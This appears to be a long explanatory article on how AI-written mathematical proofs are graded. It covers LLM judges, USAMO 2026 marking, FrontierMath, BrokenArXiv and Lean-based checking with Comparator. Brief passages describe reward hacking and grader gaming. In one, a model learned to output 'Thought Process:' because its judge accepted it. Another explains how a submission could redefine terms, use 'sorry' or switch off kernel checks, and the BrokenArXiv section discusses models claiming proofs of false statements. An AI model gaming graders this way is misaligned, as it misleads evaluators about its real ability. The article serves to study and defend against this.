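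The formula for answer checkers, p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α, can be used to estimate how these error rates would affect benchmark scores. With GPT-5.2 Pro as the judge, a model that proves 20% of the theorems would score about 49%, and one that proves 90% would score about 86%. With Llama 4 Maverick, the scores would be about 79% and 95%. In practice, weak models' scores may be less inflated than this, since their mistakes may be easier to spot.

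The judges' errors also varied by subject. They were most lenient in combinatorics, where Llama 4 Maverick's marks averaged 0.36 too high on a scale from 0 to 1 and Qwen 2.5 Max's averaged 0.30 too high. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 were about 0.15 too harsh, probably because they required details that an expert would take for granted. Some of the solvers were also weakest in combinatorics. Experts passed all of Claude Sonnet 4.5's proofs about differential equations but only 27.3% of its combinatorics proofs, and a lenient judge would hide much of that weakness.

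Formatting may have had a small effect on the marks. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max tended to give slightly higher marks to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, with correlations of about 0.16 and 0.17, but GPT-5.2 Pro did not.

*QEDBench* also gave GPT-5.2 Pro a second rubric that penalized the use of advanced theorems without proof. The correlation with the experts' marks barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.67, and the paper concludes that better instructions won't fix the judges. Ma and colleagues found large gains from rubrics, but they compared a rubric with no rubric, while *QEDBench* compared one rubric with another. A judge's marking may improve greatly when it is given the key steps, then change little with finer instructions.

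### The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad

Dekoninck and colleagues combined machine and human marking when they ran MathArena's test on the six problems of the 2026 USAMO. They had marked the 2025 contest entirely by hand. The new procedure worked as follows:

1. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted a rubric for each problem from several reference solutions, and the team rewrote most of the rubrics substantially.
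2. The same model put every proof into a standard format without changing the mathematics, so that the judges would pay less attention to style.
3. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked each proof separately. They could run code to check calculations.
4. If the three marks were within two points of each other, the proof got the lowest. Otherwise each judge read all three reports and marked the proof again, and the proof got the lowest of the new marks.
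5. The team reviewed every solution by hand, with the judges' explanations available.

The team had intended a threshold of one point, which they recommend for future tests, but a bug in the program allowed two. They took the lowest mark because, in their experience, language models grade too generously.

GPT-5.5 came first with 98.2% of the points, followed by GPT-5.4 with 95.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro with 74.4%, DeepSeek V4 Pro with 60.7%, Kimi K2.6 with 51.2%, Claude Opus 4.6 with 47.0% and Step 3.5 Flash with 44.6%. None of the six models in the first round of the 2025 test had reached 5%.

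For the three models that also served as judges, the paper compares the scores after human review with those from the combined procedure and from each judge alone.

| Model that wrote the proofs | After human review | Three judges combined | GPT-5.4 as judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge | Claude Opus 4.6 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.2% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 85.7% | 80.4% |
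| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 46.4% | 47.0% | 66.1% | 58.9% |

Human review changed the combined scores by at most 0.6 percentage points, which is one point out of 168 if each model made four attempts at each problem. GPT-5.4 alone was just as accurate, but a benchmark that relied on Gemini 3.1 Pro would have overstated Claude Opus 4.6's score by 19 points.

However, the reviewers' marks were not independent of the judges'. The reviewers could read the judges' explanations, which may have influenced them. On the two geometry problems, where many solutions ran to pages of algebra, they also assumed that the three judges had together found every error, so any error all three missed would have stayed in the final scores. The close agreement shows that people who read the judges' reasons rarely wanted to change the marks, which is weaker evidence than agreement with experts who had marked the proofs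 blind.

Rubrics caused more trouble than the team expected. Some drafts ruled out small variations on valid approaches, and minor phrasing problems often misled the judges. These problems were a major source of disagreement between the judges and the human reviewers.

### Whether judges favor their own proofs

The USAMO figures give some support to the worry that a model will favor its own proofs when grading. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored its own proofs 11.3 percentage points too high, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored its own 11.9 points too high. But Gemini scored Claude's proofs 19.1 points too high.

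Claude Opus 4.6's proofs deserved to lose more points than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, so a lenient judge had more room to overscore them. Gemini failed to deduct about 44% of the points that its own proofs should have lost and about 36% of those that Claude's should have lost. Claude failed to deduct about 22% for its own proofs and 23% for Gemini's. By this measure, Claude showed no favoritism toward its own proofs and Gemini showed a little, but the test had only six problems.

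Other results on whether models favour their own proofs are also mixed. Ma and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro overmarked its own proofs by 1.42 points on average and DeepSeek-R1's by 0.45, and slightly undermarked o3's. But o3 marked its own proofs more harshly than the others. After allowing for the quality of each proof and the strictness of each judge, *QEDBench* found that marks for proofs from the judge's own model family differed by between −0.014 and +0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is negligible.

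When language models grade proofs for a benchmark, general leniency has so far been a larger problem than favoritism. Dekoninck and colleagues have not extended this kind of marking to research-level proofs, where they think language models may be biased judges. They use Lean instead.

### Why selecting proofs is harder than measuring them

A judge's marks can also be used to pick the best of many proofs or to reward a model in training. These uses require a more accurate judge, because random errors that would cancel in an average can determine which proof is picked.

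As a judge marks more proofs, the average mark becomes more accurate but the highest mark becomes less trustworthy. Suppose that 16 proofs are equally bad and that the judge's marks have independent random errors with a standard deviation of one point. The average of the 16 marks will typically be off by 0.25 points, but the highest mark will be about 1.8 points too high on average, because picking the highest mark also picks the largest error in the proof's favor. With 1,000 proofs, the average will typically be off by about 0.03 points, and the highest mark will be about 3.2 points too high on average.

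A constant error has the opposite effect. A judge that gives every proof two extra points still picks the better of two proofs, but its scores are all too high. Comparing proofs and scoring them therefore require different strengths, and testing a judge on one task shows little about how well it does the other.

Luong and colleagues' results show a model failing as a judge when its verdicts decide which proofs are kept. They tested a method by Yichen Huang and Lin Yang in which Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a proof, checks it and repairs the faults it finds. The program returns a proof only after the proof passes five checks in a row, and it can start up to 100 separate runs on a problem until one succeeds. On the 30 advanced problems of IMO-ProofBench, the method returned a proof for 28. Experts gave it 24.8% of the available points, enough for at most seven complete proofs, so at least 21 proofs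 had passed five checks in a row without deserving full marks. The method still scored higher than a single attempt by the same model, which earned 17.6%.

That judge had neither a reference solution nor a rubric. Ma and colleagues tested selection with both. They had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and experts marked all 464. Always choosing the best proof would have averaged 4.62 points out of 7. ProofGrader's choices averaged 4.14. A judge that only labeled proofs correct or incorrect averaged 2.48, partly because it couldn't rank proofs with the same label. Comparing proofs in pairs also did worse than ProofGrader, and some of the comparison methods showed signs of getting worse as the number of candidates grew.

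This is a good result for ProofGrader, but the test used only 16 candidates, and o3 had not been trained to get high marks from the judge. Training is a harder test because the model's proofs change in response to the judge's marks. Suppose the judge passes only 1% of bad proofs, and a model makes 100 attempts at a problem it can't solve. The chance that at least one attempt earns a reward is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, and every reward goes to a bad proof. Training then makes proofs of that kind more common, so the judge's error rate rises above the 1% that its developers measured. The model that learned to answer "Thought Process:" because its judge accepted the phrase is an extreme example. Ma and colleagues and Mahdavi and colleagues both suggest using their judges to provide rewards, but neither team trained a model that way.

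### Correcting many machine marks with a few human ones

When the aim is only to measure, a benchmark can keep a lenient judge and correct for its leniency. The judge marks every solution, and experts mark a random sample of them. The estimated score is

the judge's average on all solutions + the average of (human mark − judge's mark) on the sample.

Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*. The second term estimates how far the judge's average is from the average experts would have given. If the sample is random, the corrected estimate is right on average even if the judge is bad, though a worse judge makes it less precise.

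Suppose a model writes 1,000 proofs and the judge passes 80% of them. Experts then mark a random sample of 100. The judge had passed 82 of these, and the experts pass 70. All 12 disagreements are false acceptances. Correcting the judge's overall pass rate by the difference in the sample gives an estimate of 80% + (70% − 82%), or 68%.

The standard error is approximately

√(s_J²/N + s_D²/n),

where N is the number of solutions that the judge marks and n the number that the experts mark. The standard deviation of the judge's marks is s_J, and s_D is the standard deviation of the differences between human and judge. Here s_J² is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and s_D² is 0.12 × 0.88, or about 0.106. The standard error is therefore √(0.16/1,000 + 0.106/100), or about 3.5 percentage points. The 100 human marks alone would give an estimate of 70% with a standard error of 4.6 points.

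Without the judge, the experts would have to mark about 173 proofs to reach a standard error of 3.5 points, so the judge's 1,000 marks replace about 73 expert marks. At QEDBench's estimated cost of $37 a proof, that saves about $2,700. Running the judge on more proofs would add little. Even with unlimited machine marks, the standard error would stay above 3.2 points unless the experts marked more proofs, because the uncertainty in the correction would remain.

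The judge in this example makes only one kind of mistake, accepting incorrect proofs. Real judges also reject correct ones, which makes their marks less useful for this purpose. The next table applies the same formula to the error rates from *QEDBench*, with 1,000 machine marks, 100 human marks and a true pass rate of 67.7%.

| Judge | Marks that disagree with the experts' | Standard error after correction | Human marks needed for the same precision |
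|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.7 points | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 18% | 4.4 points | 111 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4.7 points | 101 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21% | 4.8 points | 95 |

GPT-5.2 Pro's 1,000 marks improve the estimate only as much as 11 more human marks would, and Llama 4 Maverick's only as much as about one. Adding DeepSeek-V3's marks makes the estimate slightly worse than using the 100 human marks alone, although its pass rate was the closest to the experts'. Its wrong passes and wrong fails cancel in the average, but each one adds to the spread of the differences between its marks and the experts'. A consistently lenient judge is easier to correct because those differences vary less.

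Giving the judge less weight can improve the method. The benchmark multiplies the judge's marks by a weight between 0 and 1 in both parts of the formula, using the weight that gives the smallest standard error. With a weight of about 0.55, GPT-5.2 Pro's marks would be worth about 42 human marks. If the judge is useless, the best weight is close to 0 and the estimate relies on the human marks.

The correction works only if the sample is random, so a benchmark can't apply the formula to expert marks for only the proofs on which its judges disagree. The experts should also mark without seeing the judge's verdict, or they may repeat its mistakes. Each model needs its own sample, because a judge may be more lenient with one model's proofs than with another's. On the USAMO, Gemini 3.1 Pro's marks needed no correction for GPT-5.4's proofs but a 19-point correction for Claude's. Experts therefore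 still have to mark proofs from each new model, though in the example they would mark 100 instead of 1,000.

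## Problems redesigned so that a program can check more

A benchmark designer can change the problems so that experts don't have to mark proofs from every new model. The designer can ask for an answer that nobody could guess, or for a proof of a false statement, in which case any claimed proof must be wrong. The designer can also require the proof in Lean and have the kernel check it.

### Answers too large to guess

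FrontierMath, which Epoch AI launched in late 2024 and keeps mostly private, has four tiers of problems written by mathematicians, ranging from undergraduate to research mathematics. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a lecture by one of the Tier 4 problem writers, explains that every answer in that tier must be one exact number of at least about 20 digits, however abstract the question. There are 9 × 10^19 numbers with 20 digits, compared with 1,000 possible answers to an AIME problem.

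The lecture includes a public sample problem by the number theorist Ken Ono. It defines two functions, F and G, and asks for a number that takes four steps to find:

1. Find the smallest prime ℓ₁ that meets several conditions from number theory. It is 227, and the conditions also fix a second prime ℓ₂, which is 5.
2. Find the value α that F − G + F/G − G/F approaches as the input approaches ℓ₁/(4ℓ₂), or 227/20.
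3. Find α's minimal polynomial P, the simplest polynomial with rational coefficients that has α as a root, and the degree d of the number system that contains all of P's roots.
4. Compute (P(227) + P(5))^4 / d.

The answer is a whole number of about seventy digits. The last step seems to have no mathematical interest, but it turns α, the result of the hard work, into a number that a program can compare. A mistake in any earlier step would almost certainly change that number.

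According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the model can reason at length and run Python code before submitting a short Python function that returns its answer, so it doesn't have to copy out seventy digits. The function has 30 seconds to run. A correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong or missing one earns 0. Because nobody has to read a proof, FrontierMath can have hundreds of problems, while First Proof has ten per round.

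### What a large answer does not prevent

A model can guess a step of the argument even if it can't guess the answer. In 2025, Epoch AI asked 14 mathematicians to read 29 records of o3-mini's reasoning on FrontierMath problems, including 13 records that ended in the right answer. The problem writers had tried to make the problems guessproof, but in a substantial minority of the 13 the model skipped some of the intended reasoning. In one case it formed a correct conjecture and used it to compute the answer without trying to prove it. Similarly, a solver could estimate α in Ono's problem with a high-precision calculation without proving that the limit exists. o3-mini is an old model, but the marking program would still miss this kind of gap in a newer model's reasoning.

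A solver can also find a shortcut that the problem's author didn't know about. In 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, the model appeared to avoid much of the intended work by using a 2011 preprint unknown to the author.

Mistakes in the problems and the marking program also affected scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that by January 2026 a faulty grader had denied five model configurations credit for a correct answer on a test with only 48 private problems. One of the public problems had a misprint, and several models had correctly answered the problem as printed. After a larger audit, Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of all the problems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board on the corrected version, while the ranking of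 models stayed similar.

Other critics object that outsiders can't inspect the test. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum post from early 2025, argued that the public could not tell what a score meant without seeing the problems, since some might be much easier than they looked. OpenAI, which paid for FrontierMath, has access to much of it. *First Proof* (2026), the paper that launched the project of the same name, adds that answers a program can mark are also well suited to training by reinforcement learning.

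Epoch AI withholds some problems and solutions from OpenAI so it can look for signs that access to the rest helps OpenAI's models. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the others. Neither difference is statistically significant, but Tier 4 has so few problems that the comparison could miss a moderate advantage.

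FrontierMath is now close to saturation. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, and the lecture *Calabi-Yau at 50* puts OpenAI's latest models a little above 90% on Tier 4. The lecture concludes that AI can solve a typical well-defined research problem, in any branch of mathematics, 90% of the time. That is a large extrapolation from 41 private problems, all with numerical answers that their writers already knew. By comparison, GPT-6 Astra gave correct proofs for seven of First Proof's ten problems in October, and proved or disproved 3% of the open conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős.

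### Open problems whose solutions a program can test

A program can sometimes check a proposed solution to a problem that nobody has solved. For example, mathematicians had long looked for a polynomial whose roots have the symmetry group M₂₃. Trying polynomials at random is hopeless, but software can compute the symmetry group of any proposed polynomial. This problem belonged to FrontierMath: Open Problems, a separate Epoch AI benchmark, and it now has a solution.

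According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, mathematicians propose problems that have resisted serious attempts, and an editorial board reviews them. Each problem gets its own checking program, which Epoch AI tests on variants of the problem that have known solutions. Models attempt each problem four times. If the program accepts a solution, a mathematician confirms it before Epoch AI adds it to the total, and the problem then leaves the benchmark.

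According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, the first solution by an AI settled a 2019 conjecture by Will Brian and Paul Larson. By autumn 2026, AI alone had solved five of the 49 problems, and people working with AI had solved another five. Six of these ten were in the easiest of four categories, "moderately interesting", and one was in the highest, "breakthrough".

This design leaves out most of mathematics, because most open problems ask for a general proof rather than an object. A program can also confirm that a graph or polynomial has the required property, but it can't confirm that no such object exists. Epoch AI guesses that 10% to 40% of its open problems have no solution that its programs could accept, so no model can earn a point on those.

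Some programs check for strong evidence rather than proof. HorizonMath, a set of 101 open problems, includes some that ask for an exact formula for a number known only as a long decimal. Its program accepts a formula that matches the decimal to high precision, but numbers can agree to many digits without being equal. For example, e^(π√163) is less than a trillionth below the whole number 262,537,412,640,768,744. HorizonMath also needs an LLM judge to reject formulas that contain the decimal itself. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems because the custom programs that checked them could miss correct solutions.

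*Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), the HorizonMath paper, objects that outsiders must pay to use Epoch AI's checking programs. As of July 2026, only OpenAI had paid.

### BrokenArXiv: proofs of false claims

BrokenArXiv, one of MathArena's monthly tests, asks a model to try to prove a false statement. Any claimed proof is wrong, so the grader only has to recognize what the response claims.

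Dekoninck and colleagues first made the false statements by altering true ones from recent papers. GPT-6 Astra saturated that version, and since August 2026 the test has used claims that a recent paper refutes, such as a disproved conjecture. One August question asks for a proof that, in some noncommutative group with an odd number of elements, the chance that two randomly chosen elements commute (give the same product in either order) is exactly 1/17. A language model extracts each claim and checks that the paper refutes it, and a person reviews the result.

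An LLM judge then gives each response from 0 to 3 points:

| What the response does | Points |
|---|---|
| Claims to prove the false statement | 0 |
| Quietly proves a different statement, for example by adding an assumption and calling it standard | 1 |
| Admits to changing the statement, or to having no complete proof | 2 |
| Points out that the statement is false | 3 |

A changed statement earns at most 1 point if it still contradicts the paper. A model that always says it can't find a proof earns 2 points out of 3 every time, or 66.7%.

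The judge agreed with a human annotator on 95 of 100 responses, and the annotator was wrong in three of the five disagreements. Three other judges each matched its verdicts at least 96.9% of the time. ProofAutoGrader and the QEDBench judges were much less reliable because they had to follow the mathematics.

The table compares recent scores with scores on ArXivMath, MathArena's final-answer test.

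| Model | BrokenArXiv, August | BrokenArXiv, September | BrokenArXiv, October | ArXivMath, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 86.3% | 82.7% | 80.2% | 90.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.4% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 79.8% |
| Always admits failure | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.3% | 63.5% | 58.0% | 45.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.2% | 49.7% | 39.8% | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 46.7% | 49.7% | 49.7% | 38.3% |

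Gemini 4 Argon beat Claude Opus 5.5 on final answers in October but scored about half as much when asked to prove false statements. Its score of 39.8% there is an average of 1.2 points, and a response that admits failure normally earns 2. So at least 40% of its responses must have claimed to prove the false statement or an altered version of it. This matters to users who ask Gemini for proofs, and the final-answer score does not measure it.

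A model that replied "this is false" to everything would score 100% on BrokenArXiv, because every statement is false and the judge doesn't require a refutation. Mixing in some true statements would remove this loophole, which the best models don't seem to exploit yet. On the August edition, GPT-6 Astra called the statement false in 77 of its 168 responses and said in the other 91 that it couldn't prove it. The test also can't measure whether a model can prove true statements, for which MathArena uses Lean.

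### What a Lean checker guarantees

A model that wants a good mark could try to get around the Lean kernel. Lean benchmarks therefore use a further program, such as Comparator, which comes from the organization that develops Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom describe how it works in FrontierMath Erdős:

1. Comparator compiles the benchmark's copy of the statement and the model's submission separately, in closed environments.
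2. It checks that the submission proves exactly the same statement, and that every definition in the statement is unchanged. A model therefore can't redefine a term so that a hard conjecture becomes trivial.
3. It checks that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. This catches *sorry*, a placeholder that lets unfinished Lean code compile without a proof.
4. It runs the whole proof through the kernel again, in case the submission switched off the kernel's checks when it compiled.

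A proof that passes the check proves the formal statement, unless the kernel, Comparator or the closed environment has a fault. This guarantee is much stronger than one from an LLM judge or a tired referee.

Lean can also check a proof that no object of a given kind exists, which a program that tests objects can't do. Problem 74 in Erdős's list is about infinite graphs, which are networks of points and lines. Suppose that every finite piece of a graph can be colored with two colors, so that joined points get different colors, after deleting a few lines. The conjecture was that the whole graph could still need infinitely many colors, however slowly the permitted number of deletions grows with the size of the piece. GPT-6 Astra proved that if the number grows slowly enough, three colors are always enough, so the conjectured graph doesn't exist in that case.

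### ArXivLean

MathArena releases a new edition of its Lean test, ArXivLean, every quarter. Dekoninck and colleagues choose new results with short statements from recent papers and use a language model to translate the statements into Lean. An author with Lean experience then compares each Lean statement with the source paper. The model being tested receives the statement in both English and Lean and must write a Lean proof, which Comparator checks.

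One question from June 2026 requires the model to prove that there are infinitely many different ways to arrange 840 spheres in 12-dimensional space so that they all touch a central sphere of the same size.

The human reviewer also keeps only statements whose proofs a model could reasonably write in Lean, because models score close to zero without this filter. Even so, the September edition was the hardest of MathArena's three tests, and the top model, Claude Opus 5.5, proved 25 of its 53 statements. Because of the filter, that score measures performance on recent results that suit Lean, and it would be much lower on recent results in general.

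Lean makes marking almost free but makes solving more expensive, because the model has to write every step in code. Claude Opus 5.5 costs an average of $3.92 per problem across MathArena's active tests, while specialized systems for formal proof can cost over $50 per problem. GPT-6 Astra settled two of the open conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős within the budget, at a cost of $218 and $247. Including the 66 failures, the whole run cost about $10,000 per solved problem. Further attempts by Adamczewski and Bloom raised the total from two solved problems to five, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000.

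### Whether the formal statement says what was meant

Comparator can confirm that a model proved the benchmark's statement, but people still have to decide whether that statement matches the original problem. Language models now translate many of the problems into these statements. *FormalEvolve* (2026) compares three automatic translation methods on the same 50 problems, and a manual check found that 42 or 43 of each method's translations were faithful.

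The 2026 paper *Beyond Correctness*, which shares its title with the 2025 study of flawed reasoning, is about checking novelty with Lean. Its first author read seven formalizations that had compiled and found that three were unfaithful or incomplete. One left a gap in its central definition, another covered only one direction of an "if and only if" statement, and the third made the probability in the problem trivial.

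Lean can catch some bad translations. If a problem has a single right answer but Lean accepts one proof that the answer is 5 and another that it is 7, the formal statement must be wrong. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) applies this test and flags 1.8% of the problems that GPT-5.6 Sol translated and 5.4% of the statements from open-weight models. These are minimum error rates, because the test only catches errors that allow two provable answers, and Lean accepted an answer for only 46% of the open-weight statements. Two LLM judges both rated 17 of the flagged open-weight statements (7.6%) as faithful, and reversed those ratings only when told that Lean had accepted two answers.

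A mathematician may also have to decide what the original problem meant. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project that ran an AI system on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and settled nine, all with valid proofs. The nine statements came from seven problems, only four of which were clearly resolved. Problem 741 depends on a notion of density that has several definitions. The system disproved the conjecture under one definition and proved it under another, and a third version is still open.

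Translation is riskier when a grader has to translate every response instead of one statement per problem. In *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) sampled a model's answers to each of 500 problems from MATH, had a 7-billion-parameter model translate the answers into Lean statements, and searched for proofs. Lean proved at least one answer for only 28% of the problems. When they audited the proofs by hand, about 43% were faithful. The others proved something true but irrelevant, or an identity such as X = X. If the audited proofs were typical, only about 12% of the problems had a faithful proof.

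A missing proof was weak evidence that an answer was wrong, since the translation or the proof search could have failed on a right answer. The reliability of the answers Lean did prove depended on how many of the model's sampled answers the proofs covered. The leading proved answer was right 96% of the time when the proofs covered most of the samples and 20% of the time when they covered few. A stronger translator raised the share of problems covered to 79%. The method could then accept about 48% of the problems with 98% accuracy and decline to judge the rest.

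Translating whole proofs into Lean introduces a bias toward acceptance. In *LeanSide* (2026), a paper on a system that helps students write proofs, experts compared students' steps with their Lean translations. The translation was unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and for 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases the student had made a small mistake, such as multiplying matrices whose sizes don't fit. Lean couldn't compile the step as written, so the translator corrected it, despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning. A grader that worked this way would repair a wrong step and then accept it.

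### Whether to judge the statement or the proof

*Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* (Miranda, 2026) argues that benchmarks should stop grading proofs in English. If a proof is written in Lean, the kernel checks it automatically, and a person or LLM judge only has to decide whether the formal theorem is the intended one. Miranda adds that judges can agree and still all be wrong, which can't happen with the kernel. The main example is QEDBench, where experts spent over 1,000 hours grading proofs by hand, work that Miranda thinks Lean can do.

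*QEDBench* declines to use Lean because, although formal frameworks guarantee correctness, the cost of annotation limits the size of a dataset. This objection is weaker than it was. A benchmark needs only one formal statement per problem and can reuse it for every later model, so each statement has to be checked only once. If an expert took an hour to check each of QEDBench's 272 statements, which is a guess, the work would take about a quarter of the time that QEDBench spent on five models' proofs. Language models can also draft the statements now. But formalization is still expensive enough that Dekoninck and colleagues refresh ArXivLean quarterly instead of monthly.

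Miranda's argument is weakest where it claims that writing the Lean proof is the tractable part. In September 2026 the best model on ArXivLean failed on more than half of the statements, even though a person had removed those that were too hard to formalize. In some of those cases the model may have had a correct argument that it couldn't put into Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that their own scores may substantially understate mathematical ability for this reason.

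Lean also covers mathematics unevenly. The main library, mathlib, contains some very advanced objects but in January 2026 still lacked the Bessel function, which *Calabi-Yau at 50* calls the "bread and butter" of theoretical physics. If a proof relies on a standard theorem that the library lacks, the model has to prove that theorem too. Epoch AI decided against Lean for its open problems partly because it wanted to include mathematics that is hard to formalize and to measure mathematical skill separately from skill with Lean. It also worried that models might exploit undiscovered bugs. It still expects Lean to play a growing part in benchmarks.

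The two sides also want to measure different things. QEDBench tests how well language models judge proofs in English, which matters as long as people ask for proofs in English. Lean doesn't check exposition or citation, where First Proof's referees found many of the faults. Miranda's approach works best when the statement is short, the library covers the subject and the only question is whether the result is true. University textbook problems like QEDBench's probably fit those conditions better than research problems.

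### Lean in the AI results of autumn 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 proofs, including Lean proofs and papers. These solved many of the problems in FrontierMath Erdős. By October 29, Epoch AI had recorded solutions to 17 of the 68 problems, all of which had been open in August. Referees could not have read 700 research proofs in a few weeks, because at the rate of First Proof's second round the work would have taken about 1,080 referee-days.

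A Lean proof can also be too long for anyone to read. *Calabi-Yau at 50* reports that an AI system largely completed a formalization in eleven days that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's team had expected to take most of a decade. It produced about 14 million lines of Lean. Readers of such a proof have to rely on the kernel for the argument and concentrate on what surrounds it. Buzzard has set out what they should check, and *ProofVMM* (2026) summarizes the criteria:

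- The formal statement matches a trusted version of the problem.
- The code compiles cleanly.
- The final theorem is exactly the one that the authors say they proved.
- An independent program has run the proof through the kernel's rules again.

The first and third of these need a reader who knows the mathematics.

Readers also have to work out what a correct proof contains. The Lean theorem for Problem 74 proves only that some slow enough rate of growth exists. Bloom read the argument and found that it seems to work for a rate of about log n / log log n, where n is the size of the piece. This is more informative than the Lean theorem. GPT-6 Astra settled the problem in all six attempts, and after a first reading, Adamczewski and Bloom think the six proofs contain three distinct arguments. Lean can't compare proofs or judge whether their ideas are new. Bloom has written informal explanations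 of all five solutions, which he and Adamczewski describe as placeholders until experts write full papers.
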